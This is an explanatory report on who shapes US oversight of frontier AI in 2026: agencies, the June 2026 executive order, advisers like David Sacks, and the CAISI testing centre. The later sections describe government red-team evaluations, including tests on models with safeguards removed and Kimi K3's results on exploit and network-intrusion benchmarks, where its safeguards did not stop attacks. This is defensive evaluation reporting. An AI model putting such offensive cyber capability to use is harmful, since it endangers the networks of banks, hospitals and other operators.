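# Who influences frontier AI oversight in the United States: agencies, advisers and company leaders

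## Which parts of the US government can act on a frontier AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. No US agency is dedicated to regulating such models. Various federal departments and White House offices oversee them instead, mostly using powers that Congress granted for other purposes, such as controlling exports or punishing fraud. Oversight became a pressing issue in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (the "June 2026 order"), which set up a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release.

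When a company finishes training a model, does the government test it before release, and if so, which agency? Do the results go to the company, other agencies, the public, or only people with a security clearance? Which banks, utilities or security firms may use the model early? Can an official delay the release, and for how long? If the model helps someone break into a hospital's network, or breaks in by itself, who is responsible for the damage?

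No single official decides all of these questions, and some have no published answer. The June 2026 order contains no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access, according to a law-firm commentary on the legal analysis site Mondaq. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the White House was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

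### Who holds which lever

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department's measurement and standards body, and it houses an AI testing centre, CAISI. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Pentagon's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is part of the Department of Homeland Security. The June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out some of the roles below. The others come from standing law.

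| Body | Lever over a frontier model | Legal source | Compel or ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce, through NIST and CAISI | Tests models; advises on the pre-release review | NIST Act; June 2026 order, s. 3 | Asks |
| Commerce, through export controls | Restricts foreign access to models and chips | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Compels |
| Pentagon, including the NSA | NSA director designates the models that the review covers; Pentagon can exclude a supplier as a security risk | June 2026 order, s. 3(a); procurement law on supply-chain risk | Asks developers to join the review; binds its own contractors |
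| Homeland Security, through CISA | Helps design the review; issues security directives to civilian agencies | June 2026 order, ss. 2(c) and 3; Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 | Asks developers; compels civilian agencies |
| Treasury | Helps design the review; forms a clearinghouse for software flaws | June 2026 order, ss. 2(d) and 3 | Asks, on model review |
| Justice | Prosecutes computer crime and fraud | 18 U.S.C. 1028, 1030 and 1343 | Compels, through the courts |
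| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Investigates unfair or deceptive business practices | FTC Act, s. 5 | Compels evidence; needs a formal proceeding or a lawsuit to impose a remedy |
| Director of National Intelligence | Coordinates what the intelligence agencies report about AI; has no named role in the June 2026 order | Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 | No power over developers |
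| White House offices, among them the National Cyber Director and the science adviser | Advise on the review; coordinate the agencies | President's constitutional authority; for the National Cyber Director, a 2021 statute | Steer agencies; ask companies |

A developer can refuse most of these bodies, but it cannot refuse an export control. On 12 June 2026 the government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that it could not verify nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, including Americans, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The newsletter Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that officials were using export law for something it was not designed to do. That seems a fair description, since export law governs who may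 receive a technology and supplies no standard for judging whether a model is safe enough to release.

Commerce applies the same body of law to the chips companies use to train and run models. By 11 May, it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In November, Commerce added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, to its Entity List of foreign parties subject to special export restrictions.

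The Justice Department and the FTC mostly act after harm has occurred. Section 4 of the June 2026 order tells the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but the commentary on Mondaq notes that this creates no new offence or power. The Justice Department can also act against the states. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it intervened in the AI company xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The FTC has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies, and the law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents.

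### Why so much rests on consent

A statute is a law that Congress passes. It can bind private companies, set penalties and create an agency to enforce them. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the people who work for him. It can bind a company only where the Constitution or an existing statute already gives the executive some power over that company. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report on their largest training runs by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute. Executive orders can also be short-lived, and Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office.

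The June 2026 order invokes no particular statute. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the review section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Section 5 leaves each department's statutory powers unchanged and gives nobody a right to sue. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that these disclaimers conceded little, because the administration could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without authority from an existing statute or a new one. That is probably right, since the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine requires an agency that claims a power of vast economic importance to point to clear authorization from Congress. The article also predicts that judges would immediately block an unauthorized permit system, but no court has yet had occasion to test this.

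Congress had not passed such a statute by early December 2026. Bills and drafts were circulating without a consensus on what a final law should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious proposals, one still a discussion draft, that would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system, but it was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain, with a Democratic Congress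 about to face a Republican president.

So the government needs the companies to agree, but their consent is questionable when it has just shown it can take a product off the market. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is voluntary in name only. It notes that two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners. OpenAI stated publicly that the government had asked for this. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* raises the same concern and cites Emil Michael, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new coordinating body for AI. Michael has said that the administration would likely impose export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

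The request to OpenAI and the company's compliance are documented. The Center infers that OpenAI complied because of what had happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, but no one at the company confirms it in the statements the Center quotes. Just Security's article offers another possible motive. The leading developers help write the rules on early access, and such rules can keep smaller rivals out. OpenAI may have acted for both reasons.

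### How a president moves the work

The pre-release review is based on a presidential order, so the president can reassign parts of it without asking Congress. The June 2026 order puts Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of designing the review and requires them to consult other offices, including Commerce, through NIST.

The president can also influence AI policy through appointments. Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC and is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so he now investigates AI companies and helps coordinate the administration's policy toward them. The president has less control over funding because Congress appropriates it, and the June order takes effect "subject to the availability of appropriations". The White House budget office can still influence spending within that limit, and the order directs it to look for existing grant programs that could pay for AI tools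 to detect software flaws.

Classification also moves work, less visibly. Once the test that decides which models the review covers is secret, only people with clearances can run it or argue about where the threshold lies. The administration had not published the voluntary framework either by mid-October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. (Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two count as one voice.)

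Finally, a president can create a body that sits above the others. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). But where a statute gives a power to a named department, a presidential order cannot transfer it to another. The president can only press the official who holds the power, or replace that official.

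### What overlap costs and what it buys

Authority is also divided among agencies in policy areas other than AI. The average federal law delegates authority to almost three executive agencies, according to a count by Farhang and Yaver cited in the political-science article *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. The standard legal account of this pattern is *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), by the law professors Freeman and Rossi. They avoid the word "redundancy", which suggests that two agencies do the same job, and use "shared regulatory space", which also covers agencies that are each responsible for one part of a larger problem. ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, based a recommendation on their study.

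Freeman and Rossi see overlap between agencies as a form of insurance. If the bureau that regulates offshore drilling neglects its safety rules, a Coast Guard inspection may still catch the faulty rig. Competing agencies also produce information that a single agency might keep to itself, and each brings its own expertise. Overlap may protect against regulatory capture, in which public rules or agencies come to serve the industry they oversee, because the industry has to lobby several agencies instead of one. But overlap can waste effort, leave gaps that each agency assumes another will fill, and set agencies working at cross-purposes. Freeman and Rossi still favour coordinating agencies over merging them, because merging can create as many problems as it solves. In a reply, Biber (2012) treated whether to combine decisions or keep them separate as a question that is never permanently settled.

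The insurance argument applies well to frontier AI, since an NSA test for hacking ability could miss a danger that a civilian laboratory would notice. The capture argument is weaker here. It assumes that lobbying many agencies is expensive, which is less true when a company head can call the president, who directs nearly all of them.

Freeman and Rossi's explanation of why overlap lasts also applies only in part. They expect shared arrangements to be "sticky" because congressional committees, agencies and the agencies' clients all defend their share. But the review of frontier models comes from an order, which the president can rewrite at any time. In Congress, however, the prediction already seems to hold. When Democrats discussed a select panel on AI this autumn, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and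 colleagues summarize.

### Authority, influence and what counts as evidence

Formal authority is a power that a legal text gives to an office. Influence is the ability to change how the officeholder uses that power, and a person can have it without holding any office. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent illustrates the difference. His department helps design the review but does not oversee model testing. Yet he was reportedly the person Amazon dealt with when it raised concerns about Mythos, according to the lawyers whom Slaughter and May interviewed.

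Documents are the best evidence of who has authority over frontier models, but they are poor evidence of who influenced the rules. Under the June 2026 order, the NSA director designates models, but the order doesn't identify who wanted that arrangement. Comparing drafts helps show what changed. Earlier versions reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model before its release to partners, while the final text gives up to 30. The drafts don't show who argued successfully for the shorter period.

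People who make a statement under their own name can be held to it later, but they may also be claiming credit or protecting a colleague. Unnamed sources are often the only way to learn what was said on a private phone call, but readers cannot judge what those sources stood to gain. Ten articles that repeat one anonymous account provide no more evidence than the account itself.

Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the June order on 21 May but called off the ceremony. He told reporters "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives. It is reasonable to think the calls mattered,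 since they would explain why the final order was narrower. But Trump did not mention them in his statement, and he might have objected to the draft anyway.

On 3 December, members of the Super Intelligence Force met the companies that had signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments. According to the White House account carried by CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies "agreed" to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Hashim and colleagues wrote the next day that the Force had "set" a deadline. The first verb makes the deadline look like something the companies consented to, while the second makes it look like a government instruction. The White House, which has promised the industry self-policing, had reasons to prefer the first.

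## Which officials and advisers have steered frontier AI policy?

Nine people appear repeatedly in accounts of how the Trump administration has handled frontier models since January 2025. Most came from finance, technology investing or political campaigns. David Sacks co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures, and Sriram Krishnan was a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Vice President JD Vance worked in venture capital before entering the Senate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ran a hedge fund, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ran the brokerage Cantor Fitzgerald. Emil Michael was a senior executive at Uber. Susie Wiles ran Trump's 2024 campaign, and Sean Cairncross spent years at the Republican National Committee. Michael Kratsios had the longest record in technology policy, having served as the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term.

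By early December 2026, at least three of the nine had left the posts in which they worked on AI. The table's last column gives one result for each person and the kind of evidence for it.

| Figure | Post and status | Legal authority | Position | One result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | White House special adviser on AI and crypto until March 2026; then co-chair of the president's science and technology council | None over agencies or companies | Opposes government approval of models before release | Looser limits on chip shipments to China during his tenure (press report) |
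| Michael Kratsios | Director, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; in post | 1976 statute: advises the president | Rejects international control of AI | Signed the AI Action Plan of July 2025 (document) |
| Sriram Krishnan | Senior White House policy adviser on AI; apparently gone by June 2026 | None over agencies or companies | Wants other countries to build on American chips and models | Worked on the AI Action Plan (public statements) |
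| Susie Wiles | Chief of staff until 6 November 2026 | None of her own; ran the White House staff | Voluntary early access for the government | Led the group that revived the June order (unnamed aides) |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury Secretary; in post | Treasury's statutes; a design role in the June order | Fears AI-led attacks on banks; favours voluntary access | Treasury's role in the June order (document) |
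| Sean Cairncross | National Cyber Director until November 2026 | 2021 statute: coordinates and advises | Wants security work that does not slow development | Helped shape the June order (press report) |
| Howard Lutnick | Commerce Secretary; in post | Export Control Reform Act | Said in 2025 that regulation had hidden behind national security | His office's directive of June 2026 against two Anthropic models (press reports) |
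| JD Vance | Vice President; in post | None over agencies | Warned in Paris in February 2025 against excessive regulation | Led the delegation that declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration (public record) |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon under secretary for research; vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force | Powers delegated by the Defense Secretary | Wants tighter limits on Mythos-type models | Warned companies that export controls could return (named speaker) |

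### Who still holds which post

The White House announced that Stephen Miller would replace Wiles as chief of staff in *President Trump Names Stephen Miller as 33rd White House Chief of Staff* (2026), published on 6 November, three days after Republicans lost control of Congress. Miller, best known for the administration's immigration policy, started on 9 November, according to a Trump post quoted in CBS News' *Trump installs Stephen Miller as White House chief of staff* (2026).

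Cairncross left ten days later, and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer and a former cybersecurity executive at Unilever, took over. The administration's tributes, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *National Cyber Director Selected* (2026), call her the new director. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, calls her the acting director, which is probably more accurate because a permanent director needs Senate confirmation. The same tributes quote Kratsios as head of the science office, so he still held that post in late November.

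Lutnick has kept his job, though with difficulty. In November, Reuters reported that unnamed White House officials were discussing whether to remove him over chip exports, while an unnamed White House official said Trump had "complete confidence" in him, according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia scandal could cost US trade chief his job*. On 3 December, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) said he would testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

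Krishnan's status is less certain. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as the person "carrying the torch inside the White House" for Sacks and Krishnan. The wording implies that Krishnan, like Sacks, had left by June, but the article gives no date.

### Sacks's terms of employment

Trump picked David Sacks as White House AI czar in December 2024 and made him a special government employee, a category for temporary or part-time experts, who may keep their outside jobs. Sacks remained a partner at Craft Ventures. The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down* explains that the law limits such employees to 130 days of work in a 12-month period, counting only the days they work.

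Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026) reports that people wondered how Sacks could still hold the title after so long under that limit. The limit works out at two and a half days a week, so someone who kept to that pace could hold the title for years. Only a count of his working days, not the length of his tenure, could show whether he exceeded it.

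Sacks's investments raise a possible conflict of interest. A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the government can waive the bar if it finds that an interest is too small to be likely to affect the employee's work. The White House counsel gave Sacks two such waivers in 2025, one for crypto in March and one for AI in June. According to the crypto waiver, he and Craft Ventures had sold more than $200 million of holdings in that industry. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman called the allegation of a conflict false.

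The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group critical of corporate influence, accuses him of orchestrating "constant corporate giveaways" to both industries. The accusation goes further than the evidence. The waivers made his participation lawful, and many technology investors who never held office share his views on regulation. But a waiver does not remove a financial interest. His hundreds of AI-related stakes gave him a reason to prefer light regulation whatever he believed, and outsiders cannot tell how much his finances or his beliefs influenced him.

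He presided over a loosening of Biden-era restrictions on chip shipments to China, according to The Straits Times. He also signed the AI Action Plan alongside Kratsios and Marco Rubio. Under a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, he and Kratsios were to draft a federal framework for Congress. The administration published that framework a week before he left.

### What Sacks was after March 2026

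Sacks said in a Bloomberg Television interview on 26 March that his time as a special government employee had ended. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a federal advisory committee that sends recommendations to the president but cannot instruct agencies. The administration had announced PCAST's first members on 25 March in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (The White House, 2026).

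From that date, "AI czar" no longer described Sacks. The strongest confirmation is that Trump declared in September that he would appoint an AI czar (Gold, 2026, *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*). He would hardly have needed to if Sacks still held the job.

Journalists kept using other titles. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint called Sacks a "White House artificial intelligence adviser" when describing events in May. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* called him a "top Trump adviser on AI". The CBS description is accurate, since he sat on a council of presidential advisers and evidently advised the president, but the Journal's is misleading if readers take it to mean he had a staff job.

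Sacks added to the confusion by acting much like a spokesman for the administration without being an employee. The day after Lutnick's department acted against Anthropic's models in June, he publicly defended the administration, citing conversations with people "inside and outside government". *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), which reproduces his post on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, describes him as making "the administration's case".

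Ethics rules also constrain Sacks less in his new position. His PCAST work may carry its own duties, but a statute written for federal employees does not apply if he calls the president as a private citizen. His influence may therefore have been subject to fewer checks after he left.

### What a czar can and cannot do

Political scientists disagree about what a czar is. Vaughn and Villalobos, in *Czars in the White House* (2015), treat czars as a management tool, people a president appoints to coordinate work on problems that many agencies share. Sollenberger and Rozell, in *The President's Czars* (2012), reserve the word for officials who make final decisions without Senate confirmation, and argue that such appointments undermine Congress and the Constitution.

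The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law must be an officer appointed as the Constitution prescribes. An adviser without such an appointment can convene agencies, draft an order for the president to sign, and decide which disagreements reach the president, but cannot issue a regulation, grant an export licence or command a cabinet secretary.

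Tom Ridge is the usual example. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush made him White House coordinator for homeland security. He had to coordinate dozens of agencies but had no control over their budgets or staff. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security the following year, and Ridge became its first secretary.

Sacks fits this account fairly well. He could argue for looser chip controls, but Commerce had to issue the licences. He was arguably never a czar by Sollenberger and Rozell's definition, because the final decisions belonged to Lutnick or Trump. Their complaint about accountability still applies to him, since the Senate never voted on his appointment.

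Sacks left the staff in March but seems to have kept his influence, which suggests that it did not depend on his title. In May, Wiles told others that Sacks had persuaded Trump in a last-minute call to scrap the planned signing of the AI order, according to people familiar with the matter quoted by Mint. The account is second-hand, and Wiles had lost that argument. Sacks may not have been decisive, since a Washington Post report relayed in Raw Story's *Trump's abrupt reversal on popular AI policy caught insiders off guard* (2026) also names Elon Musk among the technology executives who objected. Still, both reports put Sacks among those who moved the president.

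Sacks apparently could not write the replacement order himself. Askhoma's *The Trump Administration Is At War With Itself Over AI Regulation*, relying on aides, says that Wiles took charge of a group, including Bessent and Cairncross, that was pushing to revive the order. Trump signed a narrower version twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. It seems easier for someone with access but no office to block a policy than to create one, though one episode is thin support for a general rule. If Baasch really was advancing Sacks's agenda, that supports the same conclusion, because someone still had to attend the meetings where officials settled the text.

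### Access, departments, offices and expertise

Wiles also had access to the president, because as chief of staff she managed his time and the papers that reached him. She was not usually involved in day-to-day AI policy, according to Axios, but Bessent's worries about Mythos and the financial system persuaded her to help reopen communication with Anthropic. Her influence depended on holding the job. Within two weeks of her departure, Cairncross, her ally on the order, had also lost his post.

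Bessent ran his own department, had a role in the June order and had a reputation that helped him with the companies. An unnamed source told Axios that banks and infrastructure operators trusted him as "a sober actor". But he could not use another department's powers. In November he told CNBC that Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US trade office had wanted "for months" to put Megaspeed, which was suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, on the Entity List. "But Commerce has the pen," he said, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Lutnick Backs Out Of Nvidia Hearing, Then Backs In* (2026). ABC Color's *Secretario de Comercio niega interferencia en pesquisa sobre desvío de chips* (2026) reports the same complaint.

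Bessent was shifting blame, so his account of the delay may be unreliable. Commerce and Justice responded in a joint statement that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. But nobody disputes that Commerce held the power to make the listing. Four parts of the government reportedly wanted one, and it did not happen until Commerce acted on 23 November.

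When Lutnick withdrew from a Senate hearing on chip exports on 1 December, two Republican senators threatened to subpoena him, and within hours the White House said he would appear. Congress has much less power over White House advisers, who have often refused to testify, with support from presidents of both parties.

Cairncross stood between the two types. He had firmer legal footing than Sacks, because Congress created his office by statute and the Senate confirmed him. The office coordinates other agencies and reviews their cyber budgets, but does not run their programmes. He gained influence over AI mainly by getting involved early. *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director* (Otto, 2026) recounts that he helped lead the response to Mythos and then helped shape the June order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that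 people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal he was among the officials who ordered CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Some colleagues resented this, because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

Technical knowledge appears to have counted for less. Cairncross had a central role despite having no technical or cyber background. CAISI had to stop publishing even though it had the government's main civilian testers.

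Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* cites one person familiar with the change, who said that he was removed for his lack of credentials and that replacing him was among Miller's first tasks. That doesn't explain the timing, because senators had questioned his experience before they confirmed him and his résumé hadn't changed since. It seems more likely that he was removed then because, by November, there was a new chief of staff and a run of outages had hit banks, airlines and federal agencies.

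### The case against review

In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposal, which he attributed to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, for an industry-funded body to test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. He said models would line up for tests and, since federal regulators of drugs and aircraft take years to approve new products, "China's gonna win if we do this". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him at length. He also expects regulatory capture, because large developers could afford the tests and withstand the delay, while start-ups could not.

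The worry about queues is reasonable. Experts told the Wall Street Journal that CAISI was underfunded compared with similar bodies abroad, and a short-staffed tester with many models to review will create a backlog. His comparison with drug approval is a weaker objection to the existing short, voluntary review than to the mandatory schemes he fears will follow.

In May 2025 Sacks called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but said the evidence did not justify the level of alarm. That was a fair description of cyber risk at the time, but it became harder to defend in April 2026, when Mythos proved capable of carrying out cyberattacks. In September he still told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic", and that developers should ensure their own systems are safe.

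After the midterm elections, Sacks added a political argument, predicting that Democrats would create a federal AI department, require its approval for frontier models, and use that power to suppress "dissonant thought". One incoming senator, Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, has proposed an agency that could block releases. The powers El-Sayed lists concern inspections, pauses and shutdowns; the censorship is Sacks's prediction. Still, an official who can withhold approval can also attach conditions to it, and that risk exists under either party.

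### The case for review

Bessent worried that AI-led attacks could severely disrupt the banking system, according to people quoted by Mint. Banks share software and suppliers, so one flaw can expose many of them at once. A model that finds flaws faster than engineers can fix them gives attackers an advantage, at least for a while. If the government and the banks get access to the model first, they can fix flaws before criminals have the same tool.

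The outages of autumn 2026 support part of this. Matishak reports that officials blamed them on a rush to patch vulnerabilities that AI had uncovered, and said they had no sign of a coordinated cyberattack. So frontier models had already strained infrastructure, but the immediate damage came from hurried repairs. Supporters of review can say that earlier access would allow calmer patching, while sceptics can answer that the outages happened even though Washington had early access to new models from June. Settling the matter requires knowing which models found the flaws and when the operators learned of them.

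Unnamed White House officials told TechCentral.ie that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael wanted tighter restrictions on Mythos-type models to keep them out of China's hands. The Daily Beast's *Rift emerges inside White House over AI regulation* carries nearly the same quotation, so the reports probably rest on one account. Hegseth and Michael think the American lead depends on keeping the best models away from China. Sacks also appeals to competition with China, but he thinks the lead depends on releasing models quickly. He has similarly argued that selling chips to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology.

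Wiles and Bessent stood between these positions, but closer to Sacks than the reports of infighting suggest. In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug". Wiles and Sacks both quickly played down the remark, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). Cairncross, too, was still warning against overregulation in October, Starks (2026) reported in *National cyber director*. Their disagreement with Sacks was about how long a voluntary review should last and how much say security officials should have in it.

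## What happened to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre?

CAISI, a small centre inside NIST, is the government's main civilian tester of frontier AI models. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has been renamed twice since, and had three directors between April and July 2026. Most of the leading American developers let it examine models before release, but it cannot make them change a model or hold one back.

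### Two changes of name

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after President Biden's executive order on AI. NIST (2024) described the institute's job as advancing "the science of AI safety" and addressing the risks of advanced systems, through tests, evaluations and guidelines. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude and then OpenAI's o1. UK AISI announced the o1 test on 18 December.

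Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. He said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," although the institute had issued no binding rules. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* called the change a sharp departure, while FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said the institute's main role was "more or less the same".

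FedScoop was right about the centre's daily work, which still included voluntary agreements, model tests and guidance for industry. But Commerce also told the centre to look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in foreign models, assess how widely people were adopting them, and resist what the administration considered excessive regulation by foreign governments. The centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. This gives it less scope to study dangers that nobody has yet shown in a working system, which had been a large part of what people meant by AI safety.

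In March 2026 a presentation by NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The centre continued to test American models for dangerous abilities, although that work fits under secure deployment, if anywhere.

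The second renaming had much less to do with the centre itself. In late September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", on the grounds that the new term better captured the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

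The centre's mission barely changed with its new name. A partner page at Purdue University still has the old opening sentence, which describes the centre as industry's main point of contact for testing "commercial AI systems". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses the same sentence with "SI" in place of "AI", and the tasks below it closely follow the 2025 list. Trump's order also kept the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence for the time being, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The new name may still confuse people, because the centre tests models that companies already have, while researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human.

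### What a test involves

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A public chatbot will usually refuse to help with a weapon, but the refusal shows only that its safeguards worked that time. With the modified versions, testers can estimate how much help an attacker would get after tricking the model or stealing a copy of it.

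Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The centre's mission is to lead unclassified evaluations, but its agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings.

By 5 May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST's announcement doesn't break the total down by company. It mentions testing both before and after release, so some of these evaluations may have taken place after release.

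Companies do not have to act on the results. NIST speaks of "voluntary product improvements", and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody at the companies or in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to the centre. Developers still have reasons to fix a serious flaw, including liability and reputation. But Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This may understate CAISI's contribution, because a company might not be free to publish what government testers told it about a national-security risk.

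Testing is also getting harder as companies release agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Testers used to check whether the agent had made the right booking, he said, but that check misses serious mistakes made along the way. Examining every step takes far more work, and there is still no standard method for it.

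### A published example: Kimi K3

In July 2026 the American and British testers, CAISI and UK AISI, examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by 27 July. Once weights are public, anyone can run and alter a copy, and nobody can recall them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

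They ran two tests. One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks, each involving a real flaw in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives the flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, passing a series of milestones. The last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks in June. But Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any task, while the most cyber-capable models did so on an average of 20.

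The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 sequential steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models had finished it in six and seven.

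The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers ran the American models with safeguards switched off, so refusals did not lower the scores of Kimi K3 or the American models.

The report makes only limited claims about how far this result applies to real attacks. Nobody was defending the simulated network, the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route through. Ten attempts is also a small sample. By a standard exact calculation, one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

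To compare models over time, the testers convert results into a single score, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points higher should succeed about 91% of the time. The testers usually base this score on several benchmarks, but for Kimi K3 they had only ExploitBench because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Its score therefore has a wider margin of error than the others.

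Banks and hospitals can use a report like this because it describes what attackers will soon be able to run on their own computers. But Kimi K3 was already on the market, so this was not a pre-release review. The full model assessments NIST lists since the 2025 renaming cover Chinese models and include American ones for comparison. When CAISI tests an unreleased American model, outsiders generally learn little about the result.

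### April and May 2026

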